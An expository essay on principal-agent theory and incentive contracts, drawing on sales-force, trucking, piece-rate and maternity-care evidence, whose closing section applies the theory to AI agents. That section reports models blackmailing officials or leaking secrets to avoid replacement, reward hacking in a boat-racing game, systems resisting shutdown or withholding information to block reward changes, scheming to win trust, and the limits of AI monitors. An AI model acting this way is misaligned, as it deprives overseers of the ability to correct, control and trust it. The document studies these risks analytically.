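A manufacturer can sell through its own employees or through manufacturers' representatives, who are independent and earn commission. Anderson (1985), in *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee*, studied this choice among 13 makers of electronic components in 159 American sales districts. Her main finding was that the harder it was to evaluate a salesperson's performance, the more likely a firm was to use employees and so replace commission with surveillance. Performance was hard to evaluate where salespeople had many duties besides selling or sold as a team.

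*Integration of the Sales Force* (Anderson and Schmittlein, 1984) had found the same relationship in the same industry. Manufacturers relied more on employees when performance was hard to evaluate, when the work required knowledge or relationships specific to the firm, and especially when both were true.

This is good evidence for Eisenhardt's proposition about outcome measurability, and it also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's home contractor example. A representative paid on commission has little reason to spend an afternoon on a customer's technical problem that will not lead to an order. Anderson found that districts with a lot of nonselling work tended to use employees rather than outside representatives. Company size, the amount of travel and the importance of large accounts made no difference.

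One of her findings seems to conflict with the evidence from the shopping center, where jobs that took longer to learn were more likely to carry commission. The component makers tended to use employees to sell complex, hard-to-learn product lines. The reason may be that results are easier to measure in a shop, which can credit a sale to the person who made it even if nobody can write down how to make one. When a team sells electronic components, the manufacturer can neither specify the work nor credit the result to one person. So, as Ouchi's table would suggest, task programmability alone does not settle the choice of contract.

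Another possible explanation is that a representative who has spent months learning a complicated product line is expensive to replace, so the manufacturer prefers to employ that person rather than bargain with them. Anderson's analysis recorded whether firms used employees, and a firm can control employees through training and promotion as well as surveillance. The 159 districts also belonged to only 13 companies, so they provide less evidence than 159 separate decisions would.

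### When monitoring becomes cheaper

Stores that watch their staff closely may differ from other stores in other ways that might explain their pay plans. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding who gets to monitor. Conlon and Parks (1988), in *The Effects of Monitoring and Tradition on Compensation Arrangements*, paired people as principal and agent for several rounds and varied whether the principal could monitor the agent's behavior. Pay depended less on performance when the principal could monitor. Tradition also affected pay, as it had in the stores.

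The experiment is better evidence than the store survey that monitoring itself reduces the use of outcome-based pay, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a real firm, where the agent's income for the year may depend on the contract.

American trucking companies want their drivers to drive steadily, since speeding wastes fuel and wears out the truck, but for a long time they could not see how their drivers drove. One solution was for drivers to own their trucks. Because an owner pays for the wear, ownership works much like an outcome-based contract. In the late 1980s, companies began to install on-board computers that recorded how a truck was driven. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004), George Baker and Thomas Hubbard found that driver ownership then declined where companies adopted the computers, especially on long hauls.

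In the linear model, the computer reduces the error in the measure of behavior, so the principal should put more weight on behavior and less on results. Trucking companies did roughly that. Because the companies chose which trucks to equip, the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be, but its advantage is that real companies were deciding who should own expensive equipment.

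### Piece rates at Safelite

This evidence does not show that firms choose the best contracts available. Edward Lazear was able to study that question in *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) because Safelite, an American company that installs car windshields, switched its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in the mid-1990s. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the increase came from the same workers installing more windshields, and much of the rest came from the company attracting and keeping faster workers.

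Safelite's profits also rose, and Lazear concluded that the company had apparently been using the wrong pay plan. A researcher who surveyed the industry a few years earlier would have recorded that Safelite paid by the hour and, on the usual assumption that firms choose efficient pay plans, inferred that hourly pay was efficient for installing windshields.

The job suited piece rates unusually well. Windshields are easy to count, and a bad installation is usually soon discovered and traced to the installer. Safelite made that installer redo the work in their own time and pay for the new glass. This fits the arrangement Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which a check on quality makes it safe to pay for quantity. The same 44 percent gain should not be expected in jobs where poor work takes longer to surface.

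### Paying for care or paying for health

The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two contracts took place in rural maternity clinics in the Indian state of Karnataka. In *Different Strokes for Different Folks?*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021) compared input (behavior-based) contracts, which paid providers for the care they gave, with output (outcome-based) contracts, which paid them for their patients' health.

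The participants were 135 private providers who each handled at least two deliveries a month. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two contracts or a comparison group, according to *Designing Contracts for Healthcare Providers in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials. All three groups received guidelines on good maternity care from the World Health Organization and the Indian government. Providers on either contract could earn up to about 150,000 rupees ($2,700), a little over 15 percent of a specialist doctor's salary in the state.

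| | Input contract | Output contract | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 38 | 53 | 44 |
| Basis of payment | Care above a baseline level during pregnancy, childbirth and the period after birth | Rates of hemorrhage, pre-eclampsia and sepsis below a baseline, plus a bonus if no newborn died | No payment |
| Effect on hemorrhage | Down 8.4 percentage points (23%) | Down 7.4 percentage points (20%) | |
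| Average payment | 13,850 rupees ($252) | 56,812 rupees ($1,033) | |

To keep providers from neglecting whatever a contract left out, the researchers included all the major kinds of maternity care in the input contract and all the major health outcomes in the other. They surveyed the providers about a year after signing, along with 2,895 mothers who had recently given birth at their clinics, so under the input contract they judged the providers' conduct after the event.

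Both contracts reduced postpartum hemorrhage, or heavy bleeding after birth, by nearly the same amount. J-PAL attributes this partly to providers in the two groups acting similarly, such as by making more use of drugs that reduce bleeding. Neither contract reduced sepsis. Clinics may have had little room to improve, since 99 percent of providers in the comparison group already used gloves. The contracts also didn't reduce newborn deaths or pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy, both of which providers have less control over.

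The bonus for newborn survival is an example of paying for an outcome that the agent does not think it can change. Providers generally believed that deaths after birth depended more on what families did at home. Those on the output contract may have concentrated instead on maternal bleeding, where they could expect their work to improve results.

The large difference between the contracts was in cost. For each percentage-point reduction in hemorrhage, the average provider received about 1,650 rupees under the input contract and about 7,700, more than four times as much, under the output contract.

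Luck may explain part of this gap. The survey covered about 21 mothers per provider, and the reported effects imply that roughly 37 percent of mothers would have hemorrhaged without the contracts. At that rate, chance would commonly move the figure for 21 births by ten percentage points in either direction, a larger change than either contract produced. If providers are paid when the rate falls by chance but lose nothing when it rises by chance, some payments will reward improvements that never took place. In theory, outcome-based contracts are expensive for a closely related reason when the agent cannot pay the principal.

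The fourfold ratio depends on the rates the researchers set, so it shouldn't be treated as the general cost of paying by results. A less generous output contract might have achieved as much for less money, or it might have achieved nothing. The payments also exclude the cost of checking what happened in the clinics, which a research team did for both groups. A health ministry might find it much harder to verify that a provider gave a particular drug than to count patients who fell ill, or much easier.

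Providers with and without advanced qualifications did equally well when the researchers paid for inputs, but not when they paid for outputs. J-PAL reports that under the output contract, the likelihood of hemorrhage fell by 11 percentage points more among patients of providers with specialist obstetric training than among patients of less qualified providers. The better-trained providers also seemed more likely to try new ways of delivering care.

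This makes sense if an input contract works like a checklist, which gives weak providers steps to follow but pays strong providers nothing for improvements that aren't on it. An output contract lets providers choose their method, which helps only those who have a better one. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result because the researchers randomized the contracts but not the providers' training, and the comparison splits a group of 53. In the published article, Mohanan and colleagues write only that providers with advanced qualifications "may have performed better" under output contracts.

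The differences by personality were even larger. The output contract reduced hemorrhage by 13.3 percentage points among patients of less conscientious providers, who usually perform worse, and had no effect among patients of more conscientious ones. It also worked for emotionally stable providers but not for anxious ones. Anxious people may cope badly with pay that depends on luck, which would fit the theory's emphasis on risk aversion, but neuroticism is not a measure of risk aversion. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, because the sample was small and was split in several ways.

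Conditions in maternity care favored the input contract. Mohanan, Miller and colleagues (2016) argued in *Input-based versus Output-based Incentive Contracts in Health Care* that paying for inputs is optimal when the principal knows how well each input works and can verify its use. Doctors know a good deal about how to prevent bleeding, and the guidelines told every provider what to do. Where the right treatment varies from patient to patient, or nobody knows what it is, the same trial might have had the opposite result.

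Because the contracts were randomly assigned, the researchers can say that they caused the improvement, which no survey of existing pay plans can show. However, providers in Karnataka did not choose their contracts, and the trial was not designed to show which doctors would take up or leave maternity work if one of these contracts became permanent, though workers' choices to join or leave mattered at Safelite.

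### The missing trade-off between risk and incentives

In the linear model, the agent's best share of output falls as output becomes noisier, so outcome-based pay should be weaker in riskier settings. Economists have tested this prediction more often than any other, and it has the worst record. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, collected the studies that had tested it and sorted them by whether they found a statistically significant relationship at the 5 percent level.

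| Setting | Measure of incentives | Weaker with more risk, as predicted | No significant relationship | Stronger with more risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Mainly the share of the company an executive holds | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Sharecroppers | Share of the crop the farmer keeps | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Franchising | Franchised outlet or company-owned one | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Only 3 of these 19 studies support the standard prediction, and 9 found the opposite. Franchising counts as a strong incentive because a franchisee keeps much of the profit, while the pay of a manager at a company-owned store depends less on results. Prendergast listed seven further studies, on subjects such as timber, natural gas and sales forces, and found little systematic pattern in them. He suspected that the full evidence might be even less favorable to the theory, because journals may be less willing to publish results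 that contradict it.

A tally like this gives a large study and a small one the same weight, and it counts a failure to find a relationship as a finding that none exists. Some entries also required judgment. One study of executives found the predicted relationship in a simple regression, but not after allowing for the possibility that pay and risk influence each other. Prendergast counted the second result. Still, reclassifying a few entries would not produce the clear negative relationship that economists expected.

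One of the two null results for franchising comes from Anderson and Schmittlein, who studied electronics sales forces. The difficulty of evaluating performance helped predict whether a firm used employees or outside representatives, but risk had no significant relationship with that choice. The shopping center survey found a similar pattern, in which programmability was the strongest predictor and uncertainty the weakest. Across these studies, what the principal can measure predicts the contract much better than how much risk the agent would bear.

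Agents may still care about risk. People who can tolerate it may choose risky jobs with strong incentives, which would hide the trade-off between risk and incentives in a comparison across jobs. Prendergast cites a study by Ackerberg and Botticini that tried to correct for this kind of matching between farmers and contracts. After the correction, they found that wealthier farmers were more likely to rent land. A farmer who rents pays a fixed sum and keeps the whole crop, so he bears the risk of a bad harvest. Eisenhardt's proposition about the agent's risk aversion implies this result if, as seems likely, wealth makes risk easier to bear.

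Causation may also run from incentives to risk. A company that wants its chief executive to take more risks can offer a larger stake in the firm, and a researcher will then find strong incentives at volatile companies. Prendergast's own explanation is that firms in uncertain settings leave more decisions to workers and then pay for results to keep those decisions in check.

He, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Uncertainty, Risk, and Incentives*, suggested that economists had been treating two different things as risk. A company's results may swing because of passing events, such as a bad season, or investors may not know how profitable the business is. In the second case, investors learn from the results, which are more informative when the manager works hard. It can then be worth paying for extra effort to find out whether the business deserves more investment. In their model, this benefit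 outweighs the usual cost of risk if the manager is not too risk averse.

He and colleagues tested the idea on executives' pay, using several indirect measures of uncertainty. Pay was more sensitive to performance in younger firms, firms with fewer tangible assets and firms whose earnings analysts had trouble forecasting, which suggests that uncertainty goes with stronger incentives. Because such firms also tend to grow quickly, the researchers controlled for expected growth, but they acknowledged that the control was imperfect and did not claim to have shown causation. Once they accounted for uncertainty, the estimated effect of risk on incentives often moved toward the negative relationship in the standard model, but not far enough to restore it fully.

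## Models in which the agent knows more than the principal

In the linear model, uncertainty only makes output a noisy measure of effort. The agent has one kind of work to do, and the principal could specify the ideal amount in advance. The floor manager in the shop only has to find out whether the salesperson did that amount.

The linear model suits a warehouse better than a fashion boutique. The boutique's owner can watch the buyer at every trade fair and read every order without knowing whether the buyer chose the right dresses. The model can represent this only as a very noisy rating of the buyer's effort. It leaves out the possibility that the buyer knows which dresses will sell, in which case a good contract has to give the buyer a reason to use that knowledge.

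### Assigning a task or delegating the choice

Prendergast gives the example of a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. A project manager's performance is easier to measure in Canada, so under the standard model the company would tie pay more closely to results there. In his example, the company instead ties pay more closely to results in Armenia. It knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions there, checks that the manager carries them out, and pays a salary with a small bonus. Headquarters has little idea which decisions would be good in Armenia, so it leaves most of them to the local manager. It ties that manager's pay to the project's profit because it has no other good way to keep the decisions in line with its own interests.

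In his model, the agent can work on only one of several tasks. The agent knows how much each task would bring in, but the principal knows only the probabilities. The agent also enjoys one task slightly more than the others, and the principal doesn't know which. The principal can pay to observe effort or pay somewhat more to observe output.

Suppose a manufacturer sends a sales representative to one of three towns each week. Each town is equally likely to be good or bad that week, independently of the others, and only the representative knows which are good. The representative has friends in one of the towns and would rather go there. Running a commission plan costs the manufacturer $150 a week more than checking that the representative works the required hours.

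| | Settled market | Unsettled market |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in a good town | $1,100 | $1,500 |
| Sales in a bad town | $900 | $500 |
| Average sales if the manufacturer picks the town | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average sales if the representative picks the best town | $1,075 | $1,375 |
| The same, less the extra cost of commission | $925 | $1,225 |

At least one town is good in seven weeks out of eight, so the representative's knowledge is worth $75 a week in the settled market and $375 in the unsettled one. The manufacturer should pay for hours in the settled market and for sales in the unsettled one. The two arrangements do equally well when a good or bad town differs from the average by $200.

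If the representative had no favorite town, the manufacturer could pay for hours in both markets and let the representative choose between them, since the representative would lose nothing by going to the better one. But a representative on an hourly wage who even slightly prefers the town where friends live will go there every week, however many sales the manufacturer loses.

Prendergast works out the case of two tasks whose payoffs follow the same normal distribution, with standard deviation *σ*. The better of the two is then worth *σ*/√π, or about 0.56*σ*, more on average than a task picked blindly. If *M* is the cost of measuring output, *m* the cost of measuring effort, and *B* the value the agent puts on doing its favorite task, the principal should pay for output when

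*σ*/√π > *M* − *m* + *B*/2.

The last term appears because an agent paid for output gives up its favorite task half the time. Only the left side grows with uncertainty, so outcome-based pay is better above some level of uncertainty, which is the reverse of the standard prediction.

Adding a third task raises the value of the agent's knowledge from 0.56*σ* to 0.85*σ*, so complexity also favors paying for output. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of jobs with several tasks, complexity weakens the case for paying for output, because a complex job usually has more parts that nobody can measure. Both can be right, because complexity also makes the work harder to prescribe, which favors paying for output if the principal has a good overall measure of it. A franchised restaurant's profit gives its owner such a measure, but schools have no equivalent.

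The agent could also tell the principal which task is best, but an agent paid for effort has little reason to be honest if it prefers a different task. Prendergast shows that some communication is still possible, because both parties gain if the agent identifies a task that neither of them wants. This communication raises the level of uncertainty at which paying for output becomes worthwhile, but such a level still exists.

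At moderate levels of uncertainty, the principal may do best to rule out the least promising task, let the agent choose among the rest, and keep paying for effort. If the excluded task is the agent's favorite, the agent has no preference among the others and will pick the one that is best for the principal without a reward.

The agent in this model is risk neutral, which removes the usual objection that paying by results exposes the agent to risk. If measuring output were also free, the principal could give the agent all of the output, as Harris and Raviv showed, and the model would have nothing to explain. Prendergast uses the extra cost of measuring output to represent everything that makes paying by results expensive in practice.

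The model also assumes that the agent's tastes are unrelated to which task is best. If the agent's favorite is instead the best task half the time and unrelated to it otherwise, the standard deviation at which paying for output becomes worthwhile doubles. An agent who mostly wants what the principal wants can have discretion without being paid for output, which agrees with Eisenhardt's proposition about conflicting goals.

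The result depends most on having a measure of output that stays reliable as uncertainty increases. The Armenian manager might doctor the accounts to keep a failing project alive. If doctoring them were equally easy in Canada, outcome-based pay would be less attractive in both countries, but still more attractive in Armenia. If it is easier in Armenia, the standard prediction can hold again. Prendergast compares two kinds of surgeon judged by their patients' death rates. Colleagues would probably notice if a surgeon avoided difficult appendectomies, but a surgeon doing experimental operations could turn away risky patients unnoticed.

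His formula gives this reversal only over a range, because in it a distorted measure can at worst destroy the value of the agent's effort, while the gain from choosing the right task keeps growing with uncertainty and eventually exceeds that loss. This seems too favorable to paying by results, because the surgeon's measure distorts the choice of patient, which is the decision the hospital wanted to leave to the surgeon's judgment.

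### Paying for both input and output

Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, modeled an agent who knows more than the principal about the consequences of its actions, under a contract that can use measures of both input and output. Paying for input exposes the agent to the least income risk, but it doesn't encourage the agent to use its knowledge efficiently, as paying for output does. Raith found that the principal should generally pay for both.

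The sales representative example shows why a mixture of hourly pay and commission can work well. Suppose the representative would give up $20 to spend the week with friends. In the unsettled market, a good town brings in $1,000 more than a bad one, so a commission of just over 2 percent is enough to make the representative choose a good town whenever there is one. The manufacturer can still pay mainly for hours, so the representative's income stays fairly steady.

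With one change, the linear model can show how large the share of output should be. Suppose a unit of effort produces 2 on good days and nothing on bad days, the two are equally common, and only the agent can tell them apart. The principal observes effort without error and pays *g* for each unit, plus a share *b* of output. If *e* units of effort cost the agent *e*²/2, the agent supplies *g* + 2*b* units on a good day and *g* on a bad one. The ideal would be 2 units on a good day and none on a bad one.

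Let *σ*² be the variance in what a unit of effort produces, which is 1 in this example, and let *v* be the variance of luck that arrives after the agent has acted. The best weights then add up to 1, and the share of output is

*b* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *rv*).

This counts only the later luck as a risk to the agent. Also counting the risk of an unusual number of bad days would lower the share. The results for *r* = 1 are as follows.

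| Output from a unit of effort | Variance of later luck | Best share of output | Surplus, paying for effort only | Surplus, paying for output only | Surplus, paying for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0 or 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0 or 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0 or 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Paying for effort alone yields a surplus of 0.50 in every row, because the agent works equally hard on good and bad days. When later luck has a variance of 4, output is a worse basis for pay than effort, but the best contract still gives it a fifth of the weight because it contains information that effort does not. In the standard model it would get no weight, as in the first row. Here, using output adds 0.10 to the surplus, so the principal should spend at most that much on measuring it.

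### Agents who want to look competent

In both models the agent cares about pay. Many experts also care whether the principal thinks they are competent, since that determines whether they keep their job. Prat (2005) showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that watching such an agent's actions can make its decisions worse.

His abstract numerical example fits a doctor treating two equally common illnesses, A and B, that have the same symptoms but need different treatments. A patient recovers only on the right treatment. A skilled doctor always recognizes illness A but can only guess when the patient has B. An unskilled doctor always guesses. Half of all doctors are skilled, no doctor knows whether they are skilled, and the clinic wants to keep the skilled ones.

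If the clinic sees only whether the patient recovers, a recovery raises its estimate that the doctor is skilled from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it. The doctor can best look skilled by curing patients, so the doctor follows the diagnosis. Patients then recover with probability 5/8.

If the clinic also sees which treatment the doctor chose and expects doctors to follow their diagnoses, it can work out from the treatment and the result which illness the patient had.

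| Treatment | Result | Illness | Clinic's estimate that the doctor is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A | Recovery | A | 2/3 |
| For A | No recovery | B | 1/2 |
| For B | Recovery | B | 1/2 |
| For B | No recovery | A | 0 |

Whichever illness the patient has, the doctor looks at least as good to the clinic after prescribing for A as after prescribing for B. A doctor who diagnoses B therefore does better by prescribing for A, and the clinic can't keep expecting honest prescriptions. In the only stable outcome, doctors choose the same treatment whatever their diagnosis. Half the patients recover instead of five eighths, and the clinic learns nothing about which doctors are skilled.

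This happens only when one diagnosis is much better evidence of skill than the other. If skilled doctors could recognize illness B at least three quarters of the time, following the diagnosis would again be stable, and the clinic would gain by seeing the treatment, because it would learn more about each doctor without making patients worse off. Prat proved that the principal should want to see the agent's actions exactly when doing so leaves honest behavior stable.

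The result is consistent with Holmström's principle that an informative signal can't hurt the principal, because Holmström assumes that the principal commits to a payment rule before the agent acts and can give any signal a weight of zero. Prat rules out long-term contracts of this kind. Once the clinic has seen the prescription, it will form an opinion of the doctor, so it can ignore the prescription only by arranging beforehand not to see it. It will be tempted to look later, since the information is useful once the doctor has decided.

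Prat also assumes that the agent cares only about reputation and that the work takes no effort. Observing actions therefore cannot help by preventing idling, as it does in the standard model. In an earlier version of the work, he found that agents who know something about their own ability are less tempted to conform, but that the main results still hold.

A principal can more safely observe an agent's actions when it also observes their consequences. Only the fear of a visible failure deters a doctor from prescribing the more impressive treatment, so the more often the clinic learns whether patients recover, the more often it can look at prescriptions without encouraging conformity. Prat inferred that principals should keep an action secret until its consequences are visible. He noted that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about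 a public decision until the government has carried it out.

Prat's evidence from finance is weaker. A 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny suggested that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Professionals monitor pension funds closely and discuss strategy with their managers, while investors in mutual funds mostly look at yearly returns. The result fits his model, but the two kinds of fund also have different clients, and conformity under close monitoring was only one of several hypotheses in the study.

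In Prat's example, the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency* that when one mistake is worse than the other, observing consequences can also hurt the principal. An expert who wants to be right as often as possible chooses whatever is most likely to match the facts. An engineer who thinks a bridge is 90 percent likely to be safe would therefore keep it open, even if a collapse would be so much worse than an unnecessary closure that the engineer ought to close it.

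### The two effects of uncertainty

Uncertainty makes paying for results more expensive, because the agent dislikes the risk, but also more valuable, because the principal knows less about what to tell the agent to do. In the formula *b* = *σ*²/(*σ*² + *rv*), the risk effect comes from *v* and the knowledge effect from *σ*². A researcher who measures only how much a firm's profits vary will capture a mixture of the two, which may be why the studies in Prendergast's tally disagree.

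For the same reason, Eisenhardt's propositions often conflict in uncertain businesses. Risky outcomes favor behavior-based contracts, but the difficulty of specifying the right conduct in advance favors outcome-based ones.

Which effect is stronger depends first on whether the agent learns anything in time to act on it. A farmer can respond to a change in crop prices before planting, but hail that falls after planting only adds risk. Prendergast cites a 1971 study by C. H. Hanumantha Rao of rice and tobacco growers in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Tobacco yields were much less certain, yet tobacco growers were more likely to rent their land for a fixed sum. Rao's explanation was that land suitable for rice is typically unsuitable for anything else, so rice growers could do little when prices changed, while tobacco growers had more decisions to make and needed an incentive to make them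 well.

Franchising offers a more direct test, because a franchisee has more say over the business than the manager of a company-owned outlet. Prendergast lists eight studies that measured how hard outlets are for the company to monitor, for example by their distance from headquarters, and all found more franchising where monitoring was harder. If uncertainty favors outcome-based pay because it leads companies to delegate, it should predict which outlets a company franchises but not how strongly it rewards the franchisees. Francine Lafontaine's 1992 study roughly fits this prediction. Franchising was more common in riskier lines of business, but risk had no statistically significant relationship with the royalty rate in the contract. The royalty finding is a null result from a single study, so it is only modest support.

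The balance also depends on the agent's risk aversion, *r*. If *r* is close to zero, the knowledge effect dominates even when the agent knows only a little more than the principal. If *r* is large, much of the agent's pay should depend on results only if its knowledge is very valuable.

Neither effect helps much when the principal cannot trust the measure of output. In experimental surgery, a hospital may be unable to say what the surgeon should do or to tell from the death rate whether the surgeon did it well. The hospital then has to rely on the surgeon's training and values, as the research laboratory in Ouchi's table does.

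## Which assumptions hold when the agent is an AI system

The assumptions about the agent in these models are based on human workers, such as salespeople. The models assume that the agent dislikes effort and risk, works for money, can turn the job down, and keeps to a contract that someone will enforce. They also assume that the principal can interpret whatever is observable.

Few of these assumptions hold for a coding agent, but nearly all of them hold for the company that provides it. Much of the disagreement about agency theory and AI comes from treating the agent and the company as one party.

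### Effort and payment

An AI agent's closest equivalent to effort is computation, such as generating text while it reasons. The provider or the user pays for this computation, not the model.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, propose modeling an AI agent as if it maximized the user's payment minus the cost of the work. They acknowledge that this partly conflates agents with their providers. Their evidence is a drop in Claude Code's performance on complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, who created the product, attributed the drop to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set the default effort to a middle level. To a customer on a flat subscription, the result may look much like salaried staff slacking off. But the company made those changes, so the drop is evidence about how providers economize and doesn't show that the model dislikes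 work.

Kolt (2026) objects in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives address the wrong problem. Human agents often do harm because they are disloyal, whereas AI agents often do harm because they can't do the task. For example, offering a bonus to a customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case would not make it more accurate.

This objection is weaker for more capable models, and incompetence isn't the only problem. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites simulations by Anthropic in which models from every developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. That is a conflict of goals, though it has little to do with saving effort.

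*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models work harder for money. The study gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Some prompts promised money for each correct answer, and some told the model to behave like a human participant. Neither had a detectable effect. On four of the tasks the models already averaged at least 90 percent, so a promise could not have helped much. But they solved only about a quarter of the sudokus and zero-counting problems, so they had plenty of room to improve on those. The researchers also chose high reasoning effort for models with that setting, so those models may have had little room to try harder.

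Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, also found that incentive wording in the prompt made no detectable difference to success (p = 0.62) in 240 runs with two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks. Giving the agent more resources, however, raised success on the hardest tasks from 60 to 100 percent at 4.8 times the cost. Su treats such resources as an incentive when the agent's decisions depend on them. The experiment doesn't require that interpretation, because better tools also improve a worker's output when the worker doesn't want them as a reward.

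Results for older models were more mixed. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five models that success would earn them $1,000. The models became more likely to choose that task over another, but they didn't consistently do it better. Telling them that the task was futile or meaningless reduced effort and performance in all five. Wording can therefore affect how a model performs, but not in the way a wage does. Discouragement may have this effect because it goes together with poor work in the human writing on which developers train models.

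Models can also reason about pay when an experimenter gives them a role with payoffs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which models played both employer and worker. The employers preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and the models played closer to the predictions of economic theory when they deliberated more. These results don't show that a payment outside the game would motivate a model.

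Developers might be able to build an agent that values having its own money. Kolt warns that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to manage, since the agent would have a reason to take some of its user's money.

### Risk, refusal and enforcement

An AI agent has no household to support on an uncertain income. In the linear model, monitoring had value only because the agent disliked risk. The insurance reason for behavior-based contracts therefore lapses. (Noise does have a cost in training, but for a different reason.)

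Harris and Raviv's alternative to monitoring was to sell the project to the agent, but an AI agent has no money to pay for it. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) suggest that the equivalent for a machine would be to give it the full set of human values as its goal. Nobody knows how to write those values down, but developers could move towards that goal by adding broader measures. A company could reward a system that labels photographs for its effect on advertising revenue, staff retention and bad publicity as well as for correct labels. Google's system, which labeled photographs of Black people as gorillas, would probably have scored badly on all of these measures. They would be a poor basis for an employee's wage because so much besides the employee's work affects them, but that objection mostly disappears for an agent that bears no risk. The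 remaining question is whether the measures cover what people care about.

In economics, the agent's option to refuse matters because the principal has to offer enough to make the agent accept. AI agents refuse some requests because of their training, and a better offer wouldn't normally change their answer. An AI agent that works hard by default also doesn't need the premium that Dütting and colleagues' principal had to pay under a results-based contract, although its provider may need one.

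Dismissal likewise deters only an agent that wants to stay. Kolt points out that an AI agent designed to value its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, weakening one of the main safeguards against it. Fines, prison and disgrace don't deter AI agents by default either.

During training, developers change the model's parameters directly, so a reward takes effect without a court or the model's consent. In this sense, a reward is easier to enforce than any employment contract, but it is difficult to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behavior in training, to an incomplete contract, which doesn't specify what should happen in every situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race.

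"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" traces incomplete contracts and bad reward functions to similar causes. Nobody can think of every contingency, drafting takes time and money, and some things that matter can't be verified or, in a machine's case, learned by known methods. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should look for the best imperfect reward, much as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

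Renegotiating with a very capable AI system might be harder than with an employee. An employee may demand compensation for accepting new terms, but a system that predicts a change to its reward might withhold information to prevent the change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called their remarks on such systems speculative. Withheld information would also affect monitoring, because the principal would be relying on the agent's reports to decide whether to correct it.

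### A principal who can judge

In some economic models, the agent knows more than the principal, but only within limits. In Prendergast's model, the principal doesn't know which task is best but does know what the tasks are and how likely each is to succeed. Economists have seldom modeled a principal who hasn't thought of the action the agent will take.

Many fears about AI center on actions that the principal did not foresee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines people asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, which it does with a chemical reaction that also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. An economist could model such an action only by assuming that it exists and that the principal is unaware of it, and the disaster follows almost at once from those assumptions. The economist Robin Hanson has replied that supply and demand also follow quite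 directly from their assumptions and are still useful. He thinks that people who believe AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied are the ones who need to argue for their view.

Hanson is right that a simple model can be useful, and this one supports some practical advice. A principal who hasn't thought of an action can't forbid it in a rule of conduct, and probably won't have included its harm in the measure of results. The principal is then protected only if someone sees the proposed action before it runs and recognizes the danger. But the model can't be used to estimate how often such actions will arise, which is what people disagree about.

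Agency models also leave out what an agent does with its gains. Such a model would include the money a cashier steals from the till, but not the cashier's use of that money to buy the building and evict the shop. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has described a future in which AI systems gradually gain influence at human expense. Hanson took this to imply enormous losses from delegation, but Christiano thinks ordinary losses would be enough to produce that future. Agency theory can help estimate how much AI agents gain, but it is little help in predicting whether they would use those gains against people.

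Monitoring may be hard even when the agent's actions are familiar. Kolt notes that AI agents can work at superhuman speed and scale, and that checking everything they do would defeat the purpose of delegating to them. Human attention is also limited. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may have the same faults as the agents they monitor, and people who trust these monitors could be more exposed when they fail.

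In some respects, AI agents are easier to observe than employees. Kolt mentions that AI agents can record their activities automatically, that developers can read their intermediate reasoning, and that researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. So an AI agent's actions needn't be hidden the way a traveling salesperson's are. The harder problem is often what Arrow called hidden information, where the agent knows something the principal doesn't.

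Rauba and colleagues apply the framework to systems in which one model supervises others, and argue that hidden information persists there. Each supervised model reads material that the supervisor doesn't, and the supervisor can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Nobody can reliably work out a model's reasons from its parameters, and its written reasoning may not be what led to its decision.

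They use these ideas to sort cases of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. If the model is already acting against its principal, the problem is hidden action. If it is behaving well to win trust that it plans to use later, the problem is adverse selection, the economists' term for hidden information about what kind of agent the principal is taking on. The remedies differ. Better monitoring can catch present misconduct, but a model that is still building trust has no misconduct to catch, and judging its results would only add to its good record. The principal therefore needs tests that can distinguish an aligned model from one that only appears aligned.

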